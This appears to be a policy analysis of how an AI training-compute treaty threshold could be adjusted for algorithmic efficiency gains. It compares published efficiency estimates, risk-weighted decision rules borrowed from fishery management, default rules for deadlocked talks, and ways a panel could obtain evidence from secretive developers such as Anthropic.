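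Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure is even less suitable for a treaty index, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins can also reduce costs. Epoch AI tracks compute efficiency separately. If negotiators lowered the threshold 13-fold a year when the right rate was 3-fold, it would be about 80 times too low after three years.

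### Retraining and speed contests

In a controlled comparison, researchers train models with old and new methods and count the operations themselves. This avoids much of the guesswork about compute, and developers' choices cannot bias the result. The drawback is that most published experiments, including Patel and Han's, use small models. Their 44-fold gain over six years comes to 1.9 times a year. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues raises their extrapolated gain between 2012 and 2023 to 6,930-fold, or 2.2 times a year. It attributes close to 90% of that gain, measured in logarithms, to innovations whose benefit depends on scale.

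Public speed contests provide more recent data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants train a small language model on the same data to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token. Contestants publish the method and training record behind every new best time. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP in these runs up to 2026. Almost all the time saved came from using fewer operations, and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

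The total gain was a factor of about 30. Gundlach spread it over seven years because the starting point was a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which gives a factor of 1.6 a year. Counting from 2019 is reasonable because contestants could use ideas that other people had published since then. Over the roughly two years of the contest alone, the same gain would be a factor of about 5.5 a year.

Gundlach also estimated that better data, and better choices about how much to use, would add another factor of ten. The total would then be 300 times in seven years, or 2.2 times a year. This estimate is much rougher, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it trained GPT-2.

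Contest results may not carry over to a run of 10^24 FLOP. Some of the tricks work only at one size, and the contest's founder has said that certain innovations are unlikely to scale. The fixed size also rules out methods that help only in large models. The contest implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict only a 2.9-fold gain.

### Agreement by coincidence

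Three well-known estimates seem to agree. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress* gives a figure of threefold a year, which is a halving time of 7.5 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match between the training and price estimates as real agreement and pools them.

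Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is misleading. He thinks the 8-month figure mostly reflects the switch to Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale, and the price figure mostly reflects distilling large models into small ones. Amodei's figure may count some hardware progress twice, by treating engineers' work to keep new chips fully used as algorithmic progress when the gain also appears in the company's growing compute.

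Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his explanation of Amodei's guess is speculative. He objects that a fourfold gain every year for seven years would compound to an implausible 16,000-fold, but Amodei was guessing the current rate and cited an earlier estimate of only 1.68 times a year. Byrnes is right that one of the three figures concerns running a model and the other two concern training it, so they would be different quantities even if all three were exact.

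Byrnes also shows how a fall in cost can exaggerate the gain in training efficiency. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cost $73 to train, about 600 times less, and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the chips more effectively and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data would count towards a treaty's efficiency index. Multiplied together, those two factors give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or 1.7 times a year.

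### The estimates in common units

The table converts halving times and logarithmic rates into yearly factors.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Period | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95%) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, one equation |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | 3.0 | 1.4–130 (labelled both 90% and 95%) | 2012–2023 | The same, many equations pooled |
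| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | To 2025 | Training compute for a fixed composite score |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient recipes | 9 | 3–40 | To 2025 | The same |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2–200 (author's 80% range around 20) | 2023–2025 | Least training compute to repeat a score, including copying |
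| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) | 2019–2025 | Training compute for a fixed task length |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | Varies strongly with the score | To 2025 | Cost of running a model, without hardware gains |
| Gundlach and colleagues, conference version | 2.2 | 1.8–2.6 in the first version | 2012–2023 | Training compute for a fixed loss, extrapolated from small models |
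| Gundlach, speed contest | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data | None given | 2019–2026 | Training compute for a fixed loss in a small model |

### Noise and differences of definition

Some of these estimates may be compatible. The ranges around 2.7, 3.5 and 6 overlap widely, so chance and uncertain assumptions could explain the differences between them. Epoch AI says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Data on more model families and better compute records would narrow these ranges.

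Other differences come from choices about what to measure, and more data would not remove them. In the speed contest, the rate rises from 1.6 to 2.2 when Gundlach counts improvements in data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it rises from 6 to 9 when the researchers track the most efficient recipes instead of the most capable models. The parties should settle these choices in the treaty before they ask experts for a number.

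*The Closing Window* cites a range of 3 to 60, which has both problems. The low end covers pretraining alone, while the high end also includes later training, copying and longer reasoning at run time. A rough calculation suggests how much these additions matter. Epoch AI's ninefold gain from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o1, spread over two years, is 3 times a year. Multiplying that by the preprint's 2.7 gives about 8 times a year, half the median catch-up rate of 16. Copying and errors in the compute estimates could account for much of the rest. If negotiators compromised on the geometric mean of 3 and 60, they would get about 13, which does not measure any particular kind of gain.

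Most of the data are also old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses training data that end in 2023. Of the estimates in the table, only Gundlach's includes results from 2026, and those come from very small models. The rate may have changed since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the growth of the best capability scores almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But its method for detecting such changes is too unreliable to trigger a legal adjustment. In the paper's own tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

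The ban needs a measure of the gain at 10^24 FLOP from better data and training, excluding copying and holding run-time computation fixed. No published figure measures exactly this. The two estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* come closest, although they do not hold run-time computation fixed. The time-horizon estimate also includes later training and is lower. If the panel had to name a rate before running its own experiments, it could defend anything from about 3 to 9 times a year. After three years, those rates would put the threshold between 3.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

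## Turning an uncertain estimate into a legal threshold

A treaty needs a single legal limit, but any estimate of efficiency growth comes as a range. The preprint by Ho and colleagues estimates a halving time of 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At 8 months per halving, five years contain 60 / 8 = 7.5 halvings, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^24 / 2^7.5, or 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval.

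| Years | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^21 | 25 |
| 4 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 72 |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 210 |

Suppose the parties assume that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, but it actually halves every 5. The error compounds, so the gap between the legal limit and the correct one grows by a factor of 2.9 every year. After five years, a training run at the legal limit would match a run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP on the treaty's first day, which is 210 times the original limit. If the parties instead assume 5 months and the true figure is 14, a run at the limit after five years would match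 a first-day run of only 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the original supervision threshold.

Most of this gap disappears if the technical panel measures progress each year instead of projecting an old rate. Suppose each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the panel compares each new recipe directly with the first-day recipe, the index is still off by only about that much after five years. If it measures each year's gain separately and multiplies the results, five independent errors typically combine to a factor of about 2.5. If all five are in the same direction, they compound to 7.6. Even a direct comparison leaves a range, and the parties must choose a value within it.

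### The cost of each error

A limit that is too high may permit a dangerous training run. Everyone bears that risk, including states outside the treaty, and the harm may be permanent. *The Closing Window* rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few. A state that deleted the model could not prove to a rival that no copies remained.

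A limit that is too low bans harmless work. Developers and their customers bear most of the harm, which is worst for states that have no strong models from before the treaty. MIRI accepts that a low threshold would sacrifice a huge amount of value. The panel can raise the limit again the next year, but the banned work will already have been delayed.

A very low limit is also harder to enforce. The sixteen H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored would take about five weeks to perform 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but only four hours to perform 2.4 × 10^20.

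### How far to move from the central estimate

A simple calculation shows how unequal costs should shift the limit. Suppose each halving too few costs the world an amount a, and each halving too many costs b. Let p be the probability that the current limit is still too high. Cutting the limit slightly further saves a with probability p and costs b with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile as long as a × p is greater than b × (1 − p). The parties should stop cutting when

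p = b / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally harmful, p is 50% and the central estimate is the right choice. If a limit that is too high is nine times as harmful as one that is too low, the parties should lower the limit until the chance that it is too high is only 10%. The next table assumes that the halving time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 8 months and a 2.5% chance of being below 5 months.

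| Cost of too high a limit relative to too low | Accepted chance that the limit is too high | Halving time to use | Threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 months | 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 3 | 25% | 6.8 months | 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 9 | 10% | 5.9 months | 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 39 | 2.5% | 5.0 months | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |

Choosing the cautious end of a 95% interval therefore implies that setting the limit too high is 39 times as bad as setting it too low. Governments would disagree about whether a risk of human extinction justifies that ratio. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the limit when a model reaches the same performance with less compute. It calls for a substantial safety margin until capability tests improve, but does not specify how large. The parties could use the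 formula to derive the margin from their judgement of how much worse one error is than the other.

The calculation assumes that each further halving of error adds the same amount of harm. But a disaster may become possible at one particular level of capability, which nobody knows. The right margin would then depend on how close the original limit was to that level. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress, so a large margin in the index might duplicate that buffer. Their draft also lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Such exemptions make a low limit less harmful, which is a reason to set it lower.

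American fishery managers already make this kind of calculation. In the system that Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, describe, scientists estimate the largest sustainable catch and how uncertain that estimate is. Managers then choose an acceptable probability of overfishing, and the two together determine the size of the cut:

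limit = estimate × e^(−zσ)

Here σ is the spread of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and z is larger when managers accept less risk. If they accept a 40% risk, z is 0.25. The paper found a σ of about 0.36, which puts the catch limit 9% below the central estimate. The same 40% risk would lower the five-year AI threshold by 28%, to 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP, because the AI estimate is much less certain.

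Other rules for wild animals use different levels of risk. Ralston and colleagues report that the International Whaling Commission's formula sets catches near the 40th percentile of its estimates, while an American rule for marine mammals uses the 20th percentile of estimated abundance. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019) says that a policy based on probability should give at least a 50% chance of avoiding overfishing, and lets managers weigh economic and social costs when they choose the level. Governments could likewise fix the acceptable risk when they sign a treaty, leaving the panel to supply only the estimate and its spread. A government that wanted a stricter or looser limit would then have to argue openly for a different level of risk instead of disputing the measurements.

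How the uncertainty is measured also matters. For 17 fish species, Ralston and colleagues found that the uncertainty reported in a single assessment was typically 18%, but that successive assessments of the same stock differed by 37%. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, gave estimates of the 1985 spawning population ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 million tons. A panel that used the error bars from one statistical model would probably understate the uncertainty in the same way.

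But the cautious end of a very wide interval can produce absurdly low limits. The later version of the study by Ho and colleagues has an interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 2 months would bring the threshold to 9 × 10^14 FLOP after five years, which one H100 can perform in about a second. A rule that accepts a 40% risk is far less sensitive to such extremes. It would give roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP with the wider interval, about half the figure for the narrower one.

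### Six indexing rules on the same numbers

Progress will not be as smooth as a constant halving time implies. Suppose the panel measures gains of 2, 2, 8, 2 and 2.8 times in five successive years, where the 8 comes from a new architecture. The total is again 181 times, so the central estimate still gives 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP in year five. The rules in the table differ in how they get there:

- The central rule divides the original threshold by the measured index.
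- The cautious rule makes 1.6 times as many halvings, which is the ratio of 8 months to 5.
- The floor and ceiling require a yearly fall of between 1.4 and 4 times, and carry any remainder into the next year.
- The averaging rule uses the geometric mean of the last three yearly gains, or of as many as exist.
- The band leaves the threshold alone until the measured index differs from the one in force by more than a factor of 3.
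- The fixed schedule halves the threshold every 8 months until a review after five years.

| Rule | After year 1 | After year 3 | After year 5 | Largest excess over the central rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | None |
| Cautious end | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 | None |
| Floor and ceiling | 5 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 2 times |
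| Three-year average | 5 × 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^22 | 7.0 × 10^21 | 2.5 times |
| Band | 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 2 times |
| Fixed schedule | 3.5 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 1.4 times |

The fixed schedule does well here only because its assumed rate matches the average. If the parties had written a 14-month halving time into it, the threshold would be 5.4 times too high after three years and 9.3 times too high just before the review. The advantage of a fixed schedule is that developers know years ahead what they may train.

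A ceiling on yearly change gives developers some protection against sudden cuts, but it needs the carry-over. Without it, the threshold in the example would end at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP and stay twice as high as it should be. The floor keeps the threshold falling even if a state hides its best methods. If progress stopped, though, a floor of 1.4 would needlessly cut the threshold more than fivefold in five years.

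Tuna commissions use several of these devices. The Atlantic commission, ICCAT, adopted a rule for bluefin tuna in ICCAT (2022) and kept it in ICCAT (2023). Under this rule, a formula sets the catch limit every three years, but the limit stays the same if the formula would change it by less than 1,000 tons in the east or 50 in the west. The first decrease could not exceed 10%. In an earlier draft, ICCAT aimed to keep increases within 20% and decreases within 30%. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* describes a similar formula for southern bluefin tuna, with a minimum change of 100 tons and a maximum of 3,000.

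These limits on change suit fish populations, whose numbers change slowly. If an AI threshold could fall by at most 30% a year, it would still be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after five years, thirty times too high. Heavy averaging also slows adjustment. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*, the whaling formula gives new survey data one-sixteenth of their normal statistical weight. That prevents one odd survey from changing the catch limit much, but an AI threshold calculated the same way would take years to adjust to a new architecture.

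Leaving the threshold unchanged until the measured efficiency gain exceeds a set band avoids yearly disputes over small changes, but it can cause larger disputes when the gain is close to the limit. With a band of 3, a measured gain of 2.9 leaves the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, while a gain of 3.1 cuts it to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A state that wants the higher threshold has a strong reason to contest that tiny difference in measurement. A narrower band, perhaps 1.3, would still filter out some noise, and exceeding it would lower the threshold by much less.

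For the ban, the best choice is probably the measured index at an agreed level of risk, with a narrow band and a cap on increases but not on decreases. Only a limit that is too high can cause permanent harm, so the parties have more reason to slow increases than decreases. They should also allow for the delay between updates. If the halving time is 8 months, a limit that is right on 1 January is 2.8 times too high by 31 December. The panel could set each year's limit at the level it expects to need at the end of that year, or update the limit every quarter, which would keep the error to a factor of about 1.3.

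The parties could test their rule before they sign by simulating many possible histories of progress, including jumps, plateaus and bad measurements. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* compared more than 80 rules by simulation and found that uncertainty buffers reduce overfishing but also reduce the expected catch. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) says that testing many candidate formulas settled its previously contentious catch limit. Negotiators may find it easier to accept a formula when they cannot yet tell who it will favour.

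### Sudden jumps

A yearly index responds too slowly to a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced compute needs 7.2-fold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress, and warn that the next such change might come with little notice. If one of the same size came the day after the panel set the limit, and ordinary progress continued, the limit would be about 20 times too high by the end of the year.

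Gundlach and colleagues argue that progress comes in rare architectural changes separated by long periods of refinement. The panel may recognise such a change late if it tests new methods only in small runs.

The 30-day emergency cut in the draft by Scher and colleagues lapses whenever one state withholds approval. It would help here if it stayed in force until the panel had retrained the new and old recipes and published the result. With a thousand H100s, retraining would take days or weeks, so a false alarm might delay developers by a few months at most.

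Tuna managers also have a procedure for results that their formula was not built to handle. CCSBT describes a 2012 aerial survey whose result was so low that it fell at the edge of the range used to test the formula. The scientific committee then examined the data and other evidence. In serious cases, the rules call for an urgent new assessment to determine the smallest change the commission should consider. An AI treaty could similarly define in advance what counts as a jump in efficiency, such as a measured gain of more than fourfold within a year.

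### Correcting past errors

Suppose the panel reports a yearly gain of 2.8 for two years and then discovers that the true figure was 4. The threshold is 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP when it should be 6.3 × 10^22. If the panel corrects only the future rate, the threshold will permanently be twice as high as it should be. The panel also has to correct the cumulative index, which happens automatically if it measures each new recipe against the first-day recipe.

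Correcting the index does not affect models that developers trained while the limit was too high. Countries can partly make up for overfishing by catching less later. Indonesia, for example, agreed to give up 91.3 tons of southern bluefin tuna a year until 2026 to offset an earlier overcatch, according to CCSBT. But a smaller training run next year does not make last year's model any weaker. The parties could instead require tests of the models trained in that period, and bar developers from training them further until the tests are done. Punishing developers who obeyed the limit in force would be unfair, and would give them a reason to hide their models.

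If the limit proves too low, the panel can raise it. Since a wrong increase is more dangerous than a delayed one, the treaty could require two consecutive measurements before any increase.

### What happens if the parties cannot agree on a figure

The rule for what happens when talks fail may matter more than the formula, because each side compares any proposal with what it gets by refusing. The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the old threshold in that case. After a five-year deadlock, the limit would still be 10^24 FLOP, but methods would be 181 times as efficient if they improved at the central rate. Miotti has states negotiate their disputes and gives no figure to use in the meantime.

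Suppose one state wants the threshold to halve each year and the other wants it to fall to a quarter each year, which is two halvings. Each state judges an outcome by how many halvings separate it from the state's own preference.

| Default if talks fail | Distance from the lenient state's preference | Distance from the strict state's preference | Who can better afford to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
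| No change | 1 halving | 2 halvings | The lenient state |
| Falls 2.8 times a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Falls 8 times a year | 2 | 1 | The strict state |

With no change as the default, the lenient state can offer a single halving and wait, since the strict state prefers that to nothing. A state that wants no reduction can refuse every proposal. An eightfold default gives the strict state the advantage instead. With the middle default, any change that one state wants is worse for the other, so they would probably end up with the default. Both would then know roughly what they were accepting when they signed, but they would have much of the argument earlier, while negotiating the treaty.

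A harsh default can also prevent agreement. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by majority to pause commercial whaling. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* lists among the causes difficulty agreeing on catch limits when the science was uncertain, and disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The wording of the decision implied that better science might later allow catches. According to Hammond and Donovan (2024), scientists spent eight years developing a formula for setting catch limits that allows for uncertainty, and the commission adopted it in 1994 but did not put it into effect. IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) shows that the formula was one part of a larger management scheme, which also needed rules on data and monitoring.

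Members who opposed whaling had little reason to complete that scheme, because the default already gave them what they wanted. Japan withdrew from the whaling convention in 2019 and calculated catch limits for its own waters with the same formula, according to Japan's RMP Team. The default was probably not the only cause of the withdrawal, since some members objected to whaling at any level. But agreeing on the formula did not keep Japan in the convention. An AI treaty that banned all large training after a failed vote would risk similar withdrawals.

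A better default is for the threshold to keep falling at the central rate the parties last accepted, so that deadlock neither freezes the limit nor stops all training. This default could still favour one side if progress speeds up or slows down, so it should expire after perhaps two years. After that, the panel's measured index could take effect unless both states reject it.

### How the cap affects the rate of progress

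A treaty would change the trend that its drafters used to set the schedule for lowering thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of past algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, to gains that grow with scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow further progress. Developers could not realise gains that appear only in larger training runs, and might never discover some of them.

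There is also evidence that a cap would slow research less than this suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the published experiments behind 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, far below even the proposed supervision threshold. Sanderson and colleagues likewise argue that the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress, because some improvements work at any scale.

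Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that shows whether an idea holds up in large models, so in these respects they understate the compute that research requires. They also count innovations without measuring how much each one helps, and include some that only make better use of the chips, which would not affect the treaty's index. However, Barnett tested caps on an inventor's total compute, whereas the treaty limits each run separately, so a researcher could comply with the treaty and still run many small experiments.

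The need for compute is also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount, total compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continues. A cap might therefore slow research more in the future than it would have in the past, unless researchers respond by running smaller experiments and looking for methods that suit small models.

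Research restrictions would slow progress further. MIRI expects capability forecasts to become more certain if a halt stops most work on algorithms and data. Supervised runs could use only techniques on its approved list, so the index for those runs would rise only when the technical body approved a better method. The panel could measure each technique before approval and lower the ban threshold on the day the technique became legal. But the list does not cover secret runs or runs below the supervision threshold, so setting the supervision threshold would still require an estimate of progress from unapproved techniques.

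In the five-year example, if the treaty stopped a share s of pre-treaty progress, the threshold should fall by 7.5 × (1 − s) halvings instead of 7.5. With s at 50%, it should end at 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the original schedule would set it 13 times too low. If all of the scale-dependent 88% disappeared, it should end at 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the original schedule would set it almost 100 times too low. The second case is extreme, because researchers could still discover another method as important as the Transformer through a small experiment.

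AI systems could also speed up algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could do this just by running, without new large training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, so the pre-treaty rate could turn out to be too low.

The panel could not quickly tell whether the treaty had slowed progress. If the halving time doubled from 8 to 16 months, the gain after one year would be 1.7 times instead of 2.8, a difference not much larger than the typical measurement error, a factor of 1.5. After two years the gains would be 2.8 and 8 times, which are much easier to tell apart. If the parties used the old rate until then, the threshold would have fallen to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP when 3.5 × 10^23 would have been low enough. The panel could then raise it.

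## Getting evidence from developers who keep their methods secret

An efficiency index can only account for training methods the technical panel knows about. Companies treat their best methods as trade secrets, and rival states may treat them as state secrets. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share even their loss curves. When OpenAI published its own, Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

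An index built on public methods stays accurate as long as the gap between private and public methods is steady. If private methods are always three times as efficient as public ones, and both improve threefold a year, both will have improved 27-fold after three years, and the index will show that gain. A company with private methods can train a better model at the limit than the drafters expected, but it could already do so on the first day. If the gap widens, the index understates private progress. If private methods improve fourfold a year and public ones threefold, the gains after three years are 64-fold and 27-fold, and the limit is 2.4 times too high for anyone with the private methods. A treaty could well widen the gap, because developers would have less reason to publish a method that lowers everyone's limit.

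Disclosure is also dangerous. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of four and the panel lowers the threshold to match. Developers who obey the treaty gain nothing by learning the method, but a secret project that learns it can do four times as much with the same chips. The panel therefore needs to find out how much a method saves while letting as few people as possible learn how it works. It cannot hide the size of the saving, because developers have to know the legal threshold and anyone can divide the old one by the new one. Every laboratory would learn from a sudden drop that somebody had found a more efficient method.

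### What outsiders could learn from OpenAI's loss data

OpenAI's release shows how much outsiders can infer from a partial disclosure. For METR, Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the fall in loss, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The steeper line covers only a few months. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

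More compute, better methods or both could explain the break. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving out a more mundane account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had spare computing capacity, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs. gw does not claim certainty but considers this the null hypothesis to beat. If this account is right, the steep line reflects delayed progress arriving at once, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

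The break could also be a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. The researchers' note had less review than METR's full reports.

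Even a flawless loss chart would not give an efficiency figure. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.73, but nobody knows the floor below which it cannot go. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the fall is equivalent to the following increase in compute:

((0.90 − floor) / (0.73 − floor))^(1/0.093)

The increase is about 10-fold if the floor is 0, 87-fold if it is 0.4 and 8,000-fold if it is 0.6. Some of it may have come from using more real compute. If OpenAI used ten times as much, a floor of 0.4 leaves a factor of about 9 for better methods, while a floor of 0 leaves almost nothing.

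Cotra and Denain also discuss what additional data would help. For a treaty, the most useful would be each model's training compute, followed by the losses of smaller runs with the same recipe, which would help to locate the floor. The date pretraining ended would be more useful than the release date. A competitor could learn more about OpenAI's methods from any of these figures than from the original chart.

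### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR learned far more by sending people into a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR's access still had limits.

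METR could publish its main conclusions. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

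Much of the evidence for these conclusions remains secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted items, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR therefore saw the kind of figure a treaty panel would want but could not pass it on.

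Outsiders can learn only a little by working backwards from the published conclusions. Suppose that before October 2025 half the rise in capability came from more compute and half from better methods, with efficiency tripling each year. If capability now rises 1.9 times as fast and compute grows as before, methods contribute 2.8 times as much as they did (1.4 rather than 0.5). Efficiency then grows by a factor of 3^2.8, or about 22, a year. The estimates of 1.4 and 1.1 times the old pace give factors of 7 and 3.7 a year. All of these figures include gains from longer reasoning at run time, which the treaty index should exclude.

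Critics also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. The redactions in METR's report make such disputes hard to settle. For example, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation is a factor other than AI, but the report redacts what that factor is.

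The result also depends on which models are measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Including unreleased models rules out that interpretation. A panel without access to them might not detect an acceleration until months after it began.

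### Four kinds of evidence

A treaty panel could get evidence from models that anyone can download, confidential submissions from developers, evaluators placed inside companies, or *reference runs*, in which the panel trains models on machines it controls.

| Evidence | What it measures | Cost | What a rival learns | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Scores and estimated compute of released models | A few machines and analysts | Nothing new | Index too low if private methods pull ahead, too high if released models copy stronger ones |
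| Confidential submissions | Whatever the developer reports | Little beyond staff time | The gain, and the method if the panel leaks it | Index too low |
| Evaluators inside companies | Internal runs, training compute and unreleased models | About half a person-year for a study like METR's | Potentially a great deal | Index too low if the company hides its best work |
| Reference runs | Compute each recipe needs to reach a fixed score | About 1,000 H100s, or $31 million at 2025 prices | The gain, and the method if rival experts see the code | Index too low if states hold back recipes or the runs are too small |

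Evidence from open-weight models is the easiest for both sides to accept, because each can repeat the other's work. Ivanov published the code for his study of 19 models but, for copyright reasons, not the text he tested them on. Anyone who collects the text again may get a slightly different set, so a panel would have to archive its own. Open-weight models also improve about a fifth more slowly than the overall frontier, by Ivanov's figures.

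METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what kinds of errors an outside reader could catch in confidential submissions. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had based part of its case on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

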